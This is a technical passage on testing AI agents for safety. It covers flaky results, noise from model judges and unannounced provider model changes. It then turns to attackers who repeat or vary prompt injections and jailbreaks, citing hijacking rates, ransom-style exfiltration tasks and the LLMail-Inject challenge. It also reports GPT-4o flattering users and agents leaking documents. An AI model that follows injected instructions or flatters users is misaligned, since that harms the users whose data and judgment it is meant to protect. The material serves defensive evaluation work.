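The ground truth here is the majority label of the same set of runs. If a model refuses a request 19 times and gives a harmful answer once, the true label is "refuse". The run with the harmful answer then counts as an error, and the other 19 count as correct. The majority label shows how a model usually responds, which is useful for some comparisons, but a safety gate may exist to catch the one harmful answer in twenty.

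Adding runs does not help if the majority still decides. With a violation rate of 5%, a majority vote over three runs would flag the request 0.7% of the time, while a rule that flags any violation would do so 14% of the time. The 98.7% match at temperature zero is therefore no evidence that one greedy run is enough for a safety gate. The figure is also slightly too high, because Larsen compared each single run with a majority of five that included that run.

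Larsen also reports that in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, or 13%, the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. This figure is more useful for a gate because an attacker who can repeat a request needs only one of those runs.

The study has other limits. Larger models may be more stable than the ones it tested, and the study sent only single messages to models without tools or a system prompt. This is quite different from an agent reading an instruction hidden in an email and then deciding whether to act on it.

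### Noise from the judge

A short program can judge the mail test, but many violations are harder to define. Testers often use another model to judge, for example, whether a calendar invitation reveals too much about a colleague. Sampling and rounding can change that model's verdict, just as they can change the agent's actions.

Larsen isolated some of this noise. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response across all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama 3.1, this happened with 1 request out of 643. The judge's default temperature of 1.0 probably contributed. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. It could have caused more, because this check works only when all five responses are identical.

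The choice of judge matters more. Larsen had a second judge label the responses of two of the models, and the two judges agreed 89.1% of the time. Raw agreement can be misleading when most responses fall into one category, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Jarmak's example, two graders each pass 90% of the items and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Larsen's judges had a kappa of 0.62, which by a common convention counts as substantial agreement.

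Even that figure is misleading for safety tests, because most of the agreement was about refusals. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled as complying, only 1,417 (41%) were given that label by both. One judge found compliance in 5.6% of all responses and the other in 8.3%. A team that switched from the first judge to the second would see its violation rate rise by about half, with no change in the model under test.

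Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a question's verdicts went against the majority. This flip rate was about 5% or less for half of the questions and above 20% for more than a quarter. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the two answers changed between trials, which may explain some of the flips. A safety judge would probably be consistent when the agent has forwarded a whole document and much less consistent when it has mentioned one detail from it.

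The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of agent runs and a written safety policy. They first repeated identical prompts at temperature zero to measure the judges' ordinary noise, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The new wording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that noise. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front was the most disruptive edit for three of the four smaller judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, showed no flips beyond the noise. Still, editing the judge's instructions changes the test, and a team that also changes the agent that week may not be able to tell which change moved the results.

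Judge errors distort results most when violations are rare. Suppose a model judged the mail test and caught every real violation, but also flagged 2% of safe runs. The measured violation rate would be about 4%, and half of the failures would be the judge's mistakes. The judge's error rate on safe runs has to be well below the violation rate for a failure to be good evidence of a violation.

In long agent runs, though, the agent may be the larger source of noise. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times and traced 60.5% of the variation in the overall score to automated checks of whether the agent had finished its task. Those checks gave mixed results in 16 of 32 scenarios, yet the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. This benchmark, too, tests ability, not safety, but it shows that a suite's total score can stay steady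 even when half of its tests are flaky.

### What is known about frontier agents

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on agent safety in frontier models. It contains 110 ordinary office tasks that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off a calendar that the whole company can see. Each agent tried each task five times, and a run counted as safe if the agent finished the task without harm or stopped to ask.

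GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek was safe at least once on 51.8%, so its results were mixed on about 43% of the tasks, compared with about 23% for Gemini. DeepSeek would therefore rank above Gemini if one safe attempt in five were enough to pass, but well below it if all five had to be safe.

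These figures don't measure how often the agents cause harm in everyday use, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the 300 runs they checked, and the reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. The judge's errors add up over five attempts, so if it wrongly flagged 2% of safe runs, a safe agent would fail about 10% of the tasks.

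*BLINDSPOT* reports lower rates, though it tests somewhat older models and its simulated users try to cause violations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of the scenarios in a single run and 8% at least once in five runs. If every scenario had the same 3% chance of failure in each run, about 14% would have failed at least once in five. The failures were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, much like the coding agents' successes.

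A third benchmark, *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), repeated 60 attacks on an agent three times. It describes the overall success rate as relatively stable, and in 27 of the 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But each category has only two attacks on average, so a difference of one is often half of the category.

None of these three benchmarks ran an agent more than five times per scenario. That is enough to find scenarios where the agent is badly inconsistent, but an agent with a 2% violation rate would usually complete five runs without a violation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly criticizes existing safety evaluations because they cannot be used to estimate how often a model would fail in sustained use. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends reporting the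 worst case and the frequency of serious failures as well as the average.

It is also unclear how much of the variation in frontier agents comes from the agent and how much from the judge. Larsen only partly separated the two, and only for two small models. A tester could measure the judge's share fairly easily by saving the transcripts and having the judge label each one several times, without running the agent again.

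## Model changes made by the provider

The variation described so far occurs while the model stays the same. But many agents rely on a model run by another company, which can change the model or the systems around it without touching the team's code. Such a change could make the mail assistant's violation rate jump overnight from 2% to 20%, as in the earlier example.

Suppose the team tests twenty changes on Tuesday and runs the mail test once for each. About four of the builds fail, each on a different developer's change, but none of those changes caused the problem. A developer who reruns the test will see it pass four times in five and will probably call it flaky.

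A model change made by the provider is more like a software upgrade than noise. A software project usually keeps a file listing the exact version of each outside library it uses, so an upgrade appears in the project's history, where somebody can test or undo it. A hosted model is also an outside dependency, but an update to it may leave no record in the repository. The failures that follow are informative because users now have an assistant that leaks ten times as often. However, the CI system reports them against whichever commit (recorded code change) it was testing. Blocking that commit doesn't help, but dismissing the failures as flaky is worse. The team could go back to an earlier model, strengthen the prompt or switch off the assistant's ability to send mail.

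### What can change and what pinning prevents

The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Providers offer some models under floating names, which they can switch to a newer model at any time. They offer others as snapshots, which are dated versions with fixed names. A team pins a snapshot by naming it in every request.

OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest is a floating name for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in October 2025 with 14 long conversations, most of them with a simulated user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared the results with those of a benchmark from August. In August the model scored about ten times higher for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, than for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October helpful behaviour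 was well ahead. A second model, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored about the same in both months, so the testing setup probably did not cause the reversal. A team that could have pinned the August version would have avoided this change but kept the worse model.

A model's name doesn't always show whether the provider can change the model behind it. From the 4.6 generation onward, Anthropic treats names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, as fixed snapshots and does not update their weights or configuration. Older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, pointed to the newest dated snapshot.

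ChatGPT users can't pin a snapshot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns and began withdrawing the update three days later. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, all under the same name.

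Pinning does not protect a team from changes in the software and hardware that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in these systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a version that could read longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine load-balancing change, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when engineers fixed a numerical precision problem and removed an old workaround, which exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token.

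In CI, bugs like these look much like flakiness, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same wrong server, so a single misrouting could presumably spoil an agent's whole run. The provider may take weeks to explain the problem. The first bug appeared on August 5, but according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company did not announce that it had identified the root causes until September 12, and it linked to a full explanation on September 17. Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

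Providers can also route requests to a different model deliberately. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might do this with sensitive conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this router handles requests sent through the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses. Naming a snapshot in an API request probably avoids the router, but it cannot prevent an error like Anthropic's.

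A provider can also change the filters that screen requests and answers, or the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered hidden instructions. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Pinning the weights does not prevent such changes, because the instructions are separate from the model.

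In 2026, a similar problem affected teams that build agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent that also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to write less, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API was unaffected, so pinning the model would not have helped, but pinning the toolkit's version might have.

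A team can pin a model version only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to the old name fail with an error. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 61 days after giving notice. Amazon's Bedrock service and the Google-managed version of Claude follow their own schedules. OpenAI also notifies affected customers before a shutdown. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asks whether the undated name gpt-5-mini will outlive its dated snapshot, and whether switching to that name is a safe way to migrate. Switching would avoid the shutdown but expose the team to model changes under that name.

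When a provider withdraws a model, an error is better than a silent replacement, provided the test harness doesn't count the failed request as a run without a violation. The team then has to repeat its safety tests on the new model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Refusing less often isn't always less safe, because some refusals are needless, but a test that passed only because the old model refused may fail on the new one.

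### How much behaviour changes between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, GPT-4's share of direct answers fell from 78% to 31%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

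Chen and colleagues also found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. Only 2.8% changed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so the difference between versions was much larger than sampling noise.

The study's best-known result is weaker because it mostly reflects a change in GPT-4's default answer, rather than a collapse in mathematical ability. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, but half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite. Likewise, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the June version's success rate was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version.

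These objections matter a great deal for claims about ability, but less for a team whose software ran the code exactly as the model returned it, because that software would have broken. They also apply to safety tests, where a judge that looks for one exact refusal phrase could report a regression after an update that changed only the wording of refusals.

Chauvin and colleagues also object that the study openly compared two dated versions, so it doesn't show that a provider silently changed a model under a fixed name. The study still shows how a move from one snapshot to the next could affect a team that used the floating name.

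In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied how model updates affect developers' prompts. They asked five models from the GPT-3.5 family to identify toxic comments, using four prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. Anyone using the floating model name would have received one of these updates silently. It lowered one prompt's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and raised another's by about 4.

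Overall accuracy also hid some regressions. Across the updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, and most updates that improved the overall score still made some correct answers wrong. In 63.8% of these regressions, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. A test can therefore pass consistently on one model and fail every time on the next. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases rather than relying on single answers or one overall score, and recording the prompt and model versions with each result.

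Both studies used very old models, so their percentages are of little use for judging current ones. An update can probably still affect two prompts differently, so another team's good experience with a new model is only weak evidence that it will work well for the mail assistant.

### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A user can check whether a service still runs the same model without seeing its weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released, and found measurable differences in 11. A difference doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. It may arise, for example, because the provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save money.

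Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider) for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot identify the cause of a change. No provider confirmed one, two declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method also works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

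Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. At temperature zero, such a prompt produces each token about half the time. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then only one token appears. The researchers measure the shift with the total variation distance,

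TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − r_i|

where p_i is the share of token i before and r_i its share now. If a 50:50 split becomes 100:0, the distance is 0.5. Three samples from an unchanged 50:50 prompt will all match a quarter of the time, so the researchers averaged over five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

A 23-day study found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks using the study's method would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method depends on temperature zero, but Anthropic rejects non-default temperatures on Claude 4.7 and later models.

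A more detailed fingerprint takes more requests. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sends 800 short requests at each check and adds up the evidence over time. In controlled trials it detected changes of model version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The model Kimi K2 was completely stable at its developer, Moonshot, but at DeepInfra the monitor registered a change at nearly every check in November 2025.

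These monitors can miss faults that matter to a safety test. If 0.8% of requests went to a bad server, the chance that any of 15 probes reached it would be only 11%. A harmless one-letter prompt is also unlikely to reveal a change to a filter for dangerous requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual probes and send them to the original model. Safety tests are therefore still needed when a monitor raises no alert, though an alert is a good reason to run them immediately.

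### Running the old and new agents side by side

When the mail test fails on a new commit, the team can run the agent from before the commit and the agent from after it many times each in the same hour, with the same inbox, judge and model name. Alternating between the two versions helps to ensure that a change in the provider's load or routing affects both about equally.

If the team also knows how the old version behaved earlier, it can separate two effects:

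change outside the commit = q(old, today) − q(old, earlier)

effect of the commit = q(new, today) − q(old, today)

For the mail assistant, the possible results include these:

| Old, last week | Old, today | New, today | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | The failure was the agent's usual 2% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | The commit made the agent worse |
| 2% | 20% | 20% | The provider changed something |
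| 2% | 20% | 30% | Both happened |

The measured rates will vary by chance. With 100 runs of each version, the difference between 2% and 10% is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence against the commit. With 20 runs of each, the same difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the outcomes one by one can be misleading. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions of a system give different outcomes for the same request:

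D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering or refusing. For an agent that varies between runs, D is above zero even if nothing has changed. Two runs of the mail assistant at a 2% violation rate will disagree 3.9% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two independent samples of the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. The mail assistant's team can do the same by running the old version twice.

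If both versions have worsened, a change by the provider is the most likely cause, but the judge may be a hosted model that has changed, or the simulated mail server may be broken. The team can check the judge by having it relabel last week's saved transcripts. If it now labels many more of them as violations, it has probably changed. A steady bias in the judge is less of a problem because, as Kaplan points out, it cancels in a before-and-after comparison, unless the change affects only behavior the judge fails to detect.

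If only the new version is worse, it is natural to suspect the commit, but the provider may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a model update can hurt the new prompt and leave the old one unharmed. The new prompt may even have passed its tests the day before. Blocking the commit is still right, because merging it now would make the agent less safe.

### Scheduled runs with no code change

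The side-by-side test needs an earlier measurement of the old version. A team can get one by running the safety tests on a schedule against unchanged code. Each result should include the date, the model name requested, any version the provider reports, and the settings.

Reruns a few minutes apart can't detect a change the provider made to the model overnight, because the runs at 10:00 and 10:05 both use the new model. A thousand reruns that morning would measure the new 20% failure rate accurately, but they wouldn't show that it had been 2% the day before. Replaying recorded answers doesn't help either, because a replay never contacts the current model.

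One scheduled run a day isn't enough to tell whether the provider changed something. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests silent infrastructure changes as the cause. That is possible, but ordinary sampling would also sometimes produce a single failure.

Suppose instead that the team runs the mail test 50 times every night and raises an alert if five or more of those runs end in a violation. At the usual 2% violation rate, this causes a false alert about once in 300 nights. If the rate rises to 20%, the chance of an alert on the first night is 98%. If it rises to 10%, the chance is 57% on the first night and 92% within three nights. The alert should go to whoever is responsible for the agent, since no developer's commit is under test.

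The scheduled runs should use the same settings as the deployed agent, including its reasoning setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's behaviour worsened steadily with reasoning off as the harmful share of the training data grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the data was harmful. Kaplan tested only two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so hosted models may behave differently. Still, a provider that lowers the default amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, could expose a weakness that earlier tests missed. A team that relies on the default should set the reasoning level explicitly where it can, and run some of its scheduled tests with less reasoning.

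## Attackers who vary and try again

In a security test, part of the input comes from an attacker who wants the agent to fail and can keep trying until it does. Most causes of flakiness, such as a slow mail server, are accidental and aren't timed to do the most harm.

So far, every run of the mail test has used the same message from the outsider. A real outsider could resend that message, and the attempts would then differ only because of the assistant's own randomness. They could also send a different message each time, taken from a collection of known attacks or from a program that writes new ones. Or they could find out how the assistant and its defences respond and adapt the next message to that.

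A fixed violation rate, q, is a good model of an attacker who resends the same message. When an attacker draws messages from a collection, q is only an average over that collection. It is a poor guide to an attacker who adapts, because the chance of success rises as the attacker learns.

### The chance of at least one success

If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

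1 − (1 − q)^k.

This is the formula for a suite of many tests, with attempts in place of tests.

| Violation rate (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

When the success rate per attempt, q, is small, an attacker who makes 1/q attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the mail assistant's rate of 2%, an attacker needs 35 attempts for an even chance of getting the document. After the bad prompt edit, which raises the rate to 10%, seven attempts are enough.

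An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates prompt injection with an email that an attacker could send to a thousand inboxes. At a violation rate of 2%, about 20 of those emails would cause a leak.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A mail provider may block the sender after the first few attempts, and Anthropic notes that repeated tries make detection more likely. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

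### Why an average rate can mislead

Suppose a team has 100 scenarios, each with a different inbox and request, and tests two agents on them. Agent A has a 1% violation rate in every scenario. Agent B always fails one scenario and never fails the other 99. If the team runs each scenario once, both agents average one violation. But if an attacker makes 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeds at least once in about 63 scenarios against agent A and in only one against agent B.

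When the rates differ, the expected share of scenarios that fall within k attempts is the average over all n of them:

S(k) = (1/n) Σ_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^k]

Here q_i is the violation rate in scenario i. For a given average rate, S(k) is highest when all scenarios have the same violation rate, because extra attempts add little where an attack already succeeds most of the time. Putting the average rate into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on S(k), as long as attempts at each scenario are independent.

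The two agents also behave differently in CI and need different fixes. If the gate runs every scenario once and blocks on any violation, agent B fails every build on the same scenario, so a developer can reproduce the problem and fix it. Agent A fails 63% of builds, usually on a different scenario each time, which looks like ordinary flakiness. Agent A probably needs a broader fix, such as asking the user before sending mail to a new address.

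The same arithmetic favours an attacker who varies the messages. Suppose 1% of the messages in a large collection always work on the assistant and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who picks 100 different messages at random and sends each once has a 63% chance. A test that repeats a single attack many times measures that attack's success rate precisely but may be a poor guide to whether other attacks will work.

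### Hijacking rates at one attempt and at many

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether hidden instructions could make an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) carry out five malicious tasks. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than others.

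The five tasks also differed in how much damage they would do. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send the user's largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task's rate as well as the average, since a low rate for the ransom task may matter more than a high one for the harmless email.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Attackers hijacked an agent that operated a computer screen in 17.8% of cases with one attempt and in 78.6% within 200 attempts. Here too, if every attempt had been 17.8% likely to succeed, the figure would have come close to 100% long before the 200th attempt. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

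Newer models do much better on known attacks. For the Fable 5.1 system card, the security company Gray Swan tested models on 37 scenarios with attacks from its public competitions. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within a number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
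| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Those models may have run with different safeguards from Anthropic's, so the comparison is not exact. Fable 5.1's failure rate at 15 attempts also varied by task, from 4.1% when it operated a computer screen to 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

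Gray Swan also ran a stronger test, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. These are the results with thinking (the model's reasoning mode) switched on and without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected instructions:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
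|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 when measured by attempts, but the two are close when measured by scenarios. The choice of measure also affects how effective a safeguard looks. With the detectors on, Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt fell by 78%, to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell by only 42%, to 18.

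Fable 5.1 was the safest of these models against the competition attacks, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did better against the trained attacker. The two tests used different scenarios, so the attacker's training may not be the only reason the ranking changed. Anthropic also describes the second test as deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Still, a team that chose its model from the first table might choose differently after seeing the second.

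Small differences in such tables can be noise. With thinking off, 0.15% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded without the detectors and 0.20% succeeded with them. That is about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts, a difference too small to suggest that the detectors made the model less safe.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and it means little without the rule for counting attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a survival rate in a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be invalid, however many patients took part.

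Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately. For a safety test, this means using the same attacker goals, the same counting rule, and a judge that is about equally accurate for both rates.

Their main example comes from an earlier study of jailbreaks against Llama 2, in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the model gave 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the method succeeded if the judge accepted it. The other method had one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the first method could have scored far higher even if each of its responses was no more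 likely to succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses under every combination of settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. The average barely changed because many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. A team that changed its agent's temperature could miss the same effect if its gate ran each scenario only once.

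The researchers also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. In an earlier study, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%. Much of that method's apparent strength may therefore have come from the number of attempts. A test that allows many attempts should include plain repetition as a baseline.

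Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A mail scenario would have the same fault if the user had earlier asked the assistant to send documents to the outsider's address.

The judge can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

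measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real violations that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

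False positives add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, a perfectly safe agent has a 63% chance of appearing to fail a scenario at least once in 100 attempts. A result that depends on one successful attack in many attempts therefore needs a second check.

### How counting and judging change the results

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much these choices matter. They tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests. On one model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and one that wraps it in a fictional story scored 32% with one response per request. When both had at most five, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%.

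The number of responses doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the rates vary by chance, but a swing from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead is large for a set of 50 requests.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2. When they sent each request once, none succeeded under any of three judges. When they sent each one 100 times, at the default temperature of the software they used, 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, depending on the judge. The judge that gave 100% only checked whether a response lacked certain refusal phrases, so it also counted incoherent text as a success. An informal manual review put the share at about 42%. Even by that lower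 figure, a suite that ran each request once would have given a perfect score to a model that complied with roughly two in five requests when each was sent 100 times.

The phrase-matching judge was even less reliable for attacks that translate a request into a less common language. It gave them a success rate of 96.0%, while a model that checked for a specific and convincing answer gave 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

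Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, propose a stricter definition of success, counting a jailbreak only if a judge labels it harmful in every one of k evaluations. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. The rates didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from the judge's randomness. The evaluation set had only ten requests, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

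Requiring every verdict to agree is a poor rule for a safety gate, because a judge that catches 95% of real violations would catch the same violation ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Requiring the attack itself to work in every run would be even worse. An attack that succeeds half the time would succeed in all ten runs only about once in a thousand tries, so a team using this rule would record a serious weakness as noise. Monteuuis and colleagues want to know which jailbreaks work reliably, but a safety gate has to detect any attack that works at all.

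A team comparing two versions of its own agent can meet the conditions for comparison more easily than researchers comparing results from different papers, because it can keep the scenarios, number of attempts, settings and judge fixed. Mistakes are still possible. Gray Swan discovered that some runs in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had been thinking, because a default setting had changed.

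### How many attempts real attackers need

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge that is the closest large experiment to the mail test. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated mail assistant. In each attempt, a participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent an unauthorised message and the defences did not detect the attack. Participants knew which defences they faced and received feedback on every attempt.

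Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase succeeded, but many teams eventually succeeded. In one level, they had to steal a profit forecast from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried this level beat a text classifier, 32% beat a second model acting as a detector, and 17% beat all the defences combined. The rate per submission also depends on where teams chose to spend their effort, so Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count teams.

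They also counted how many attempts the successful teams made before their first success:

| Defence | Average attempts | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 159 | 519 |
| Second model as detector | 506 | 948 |

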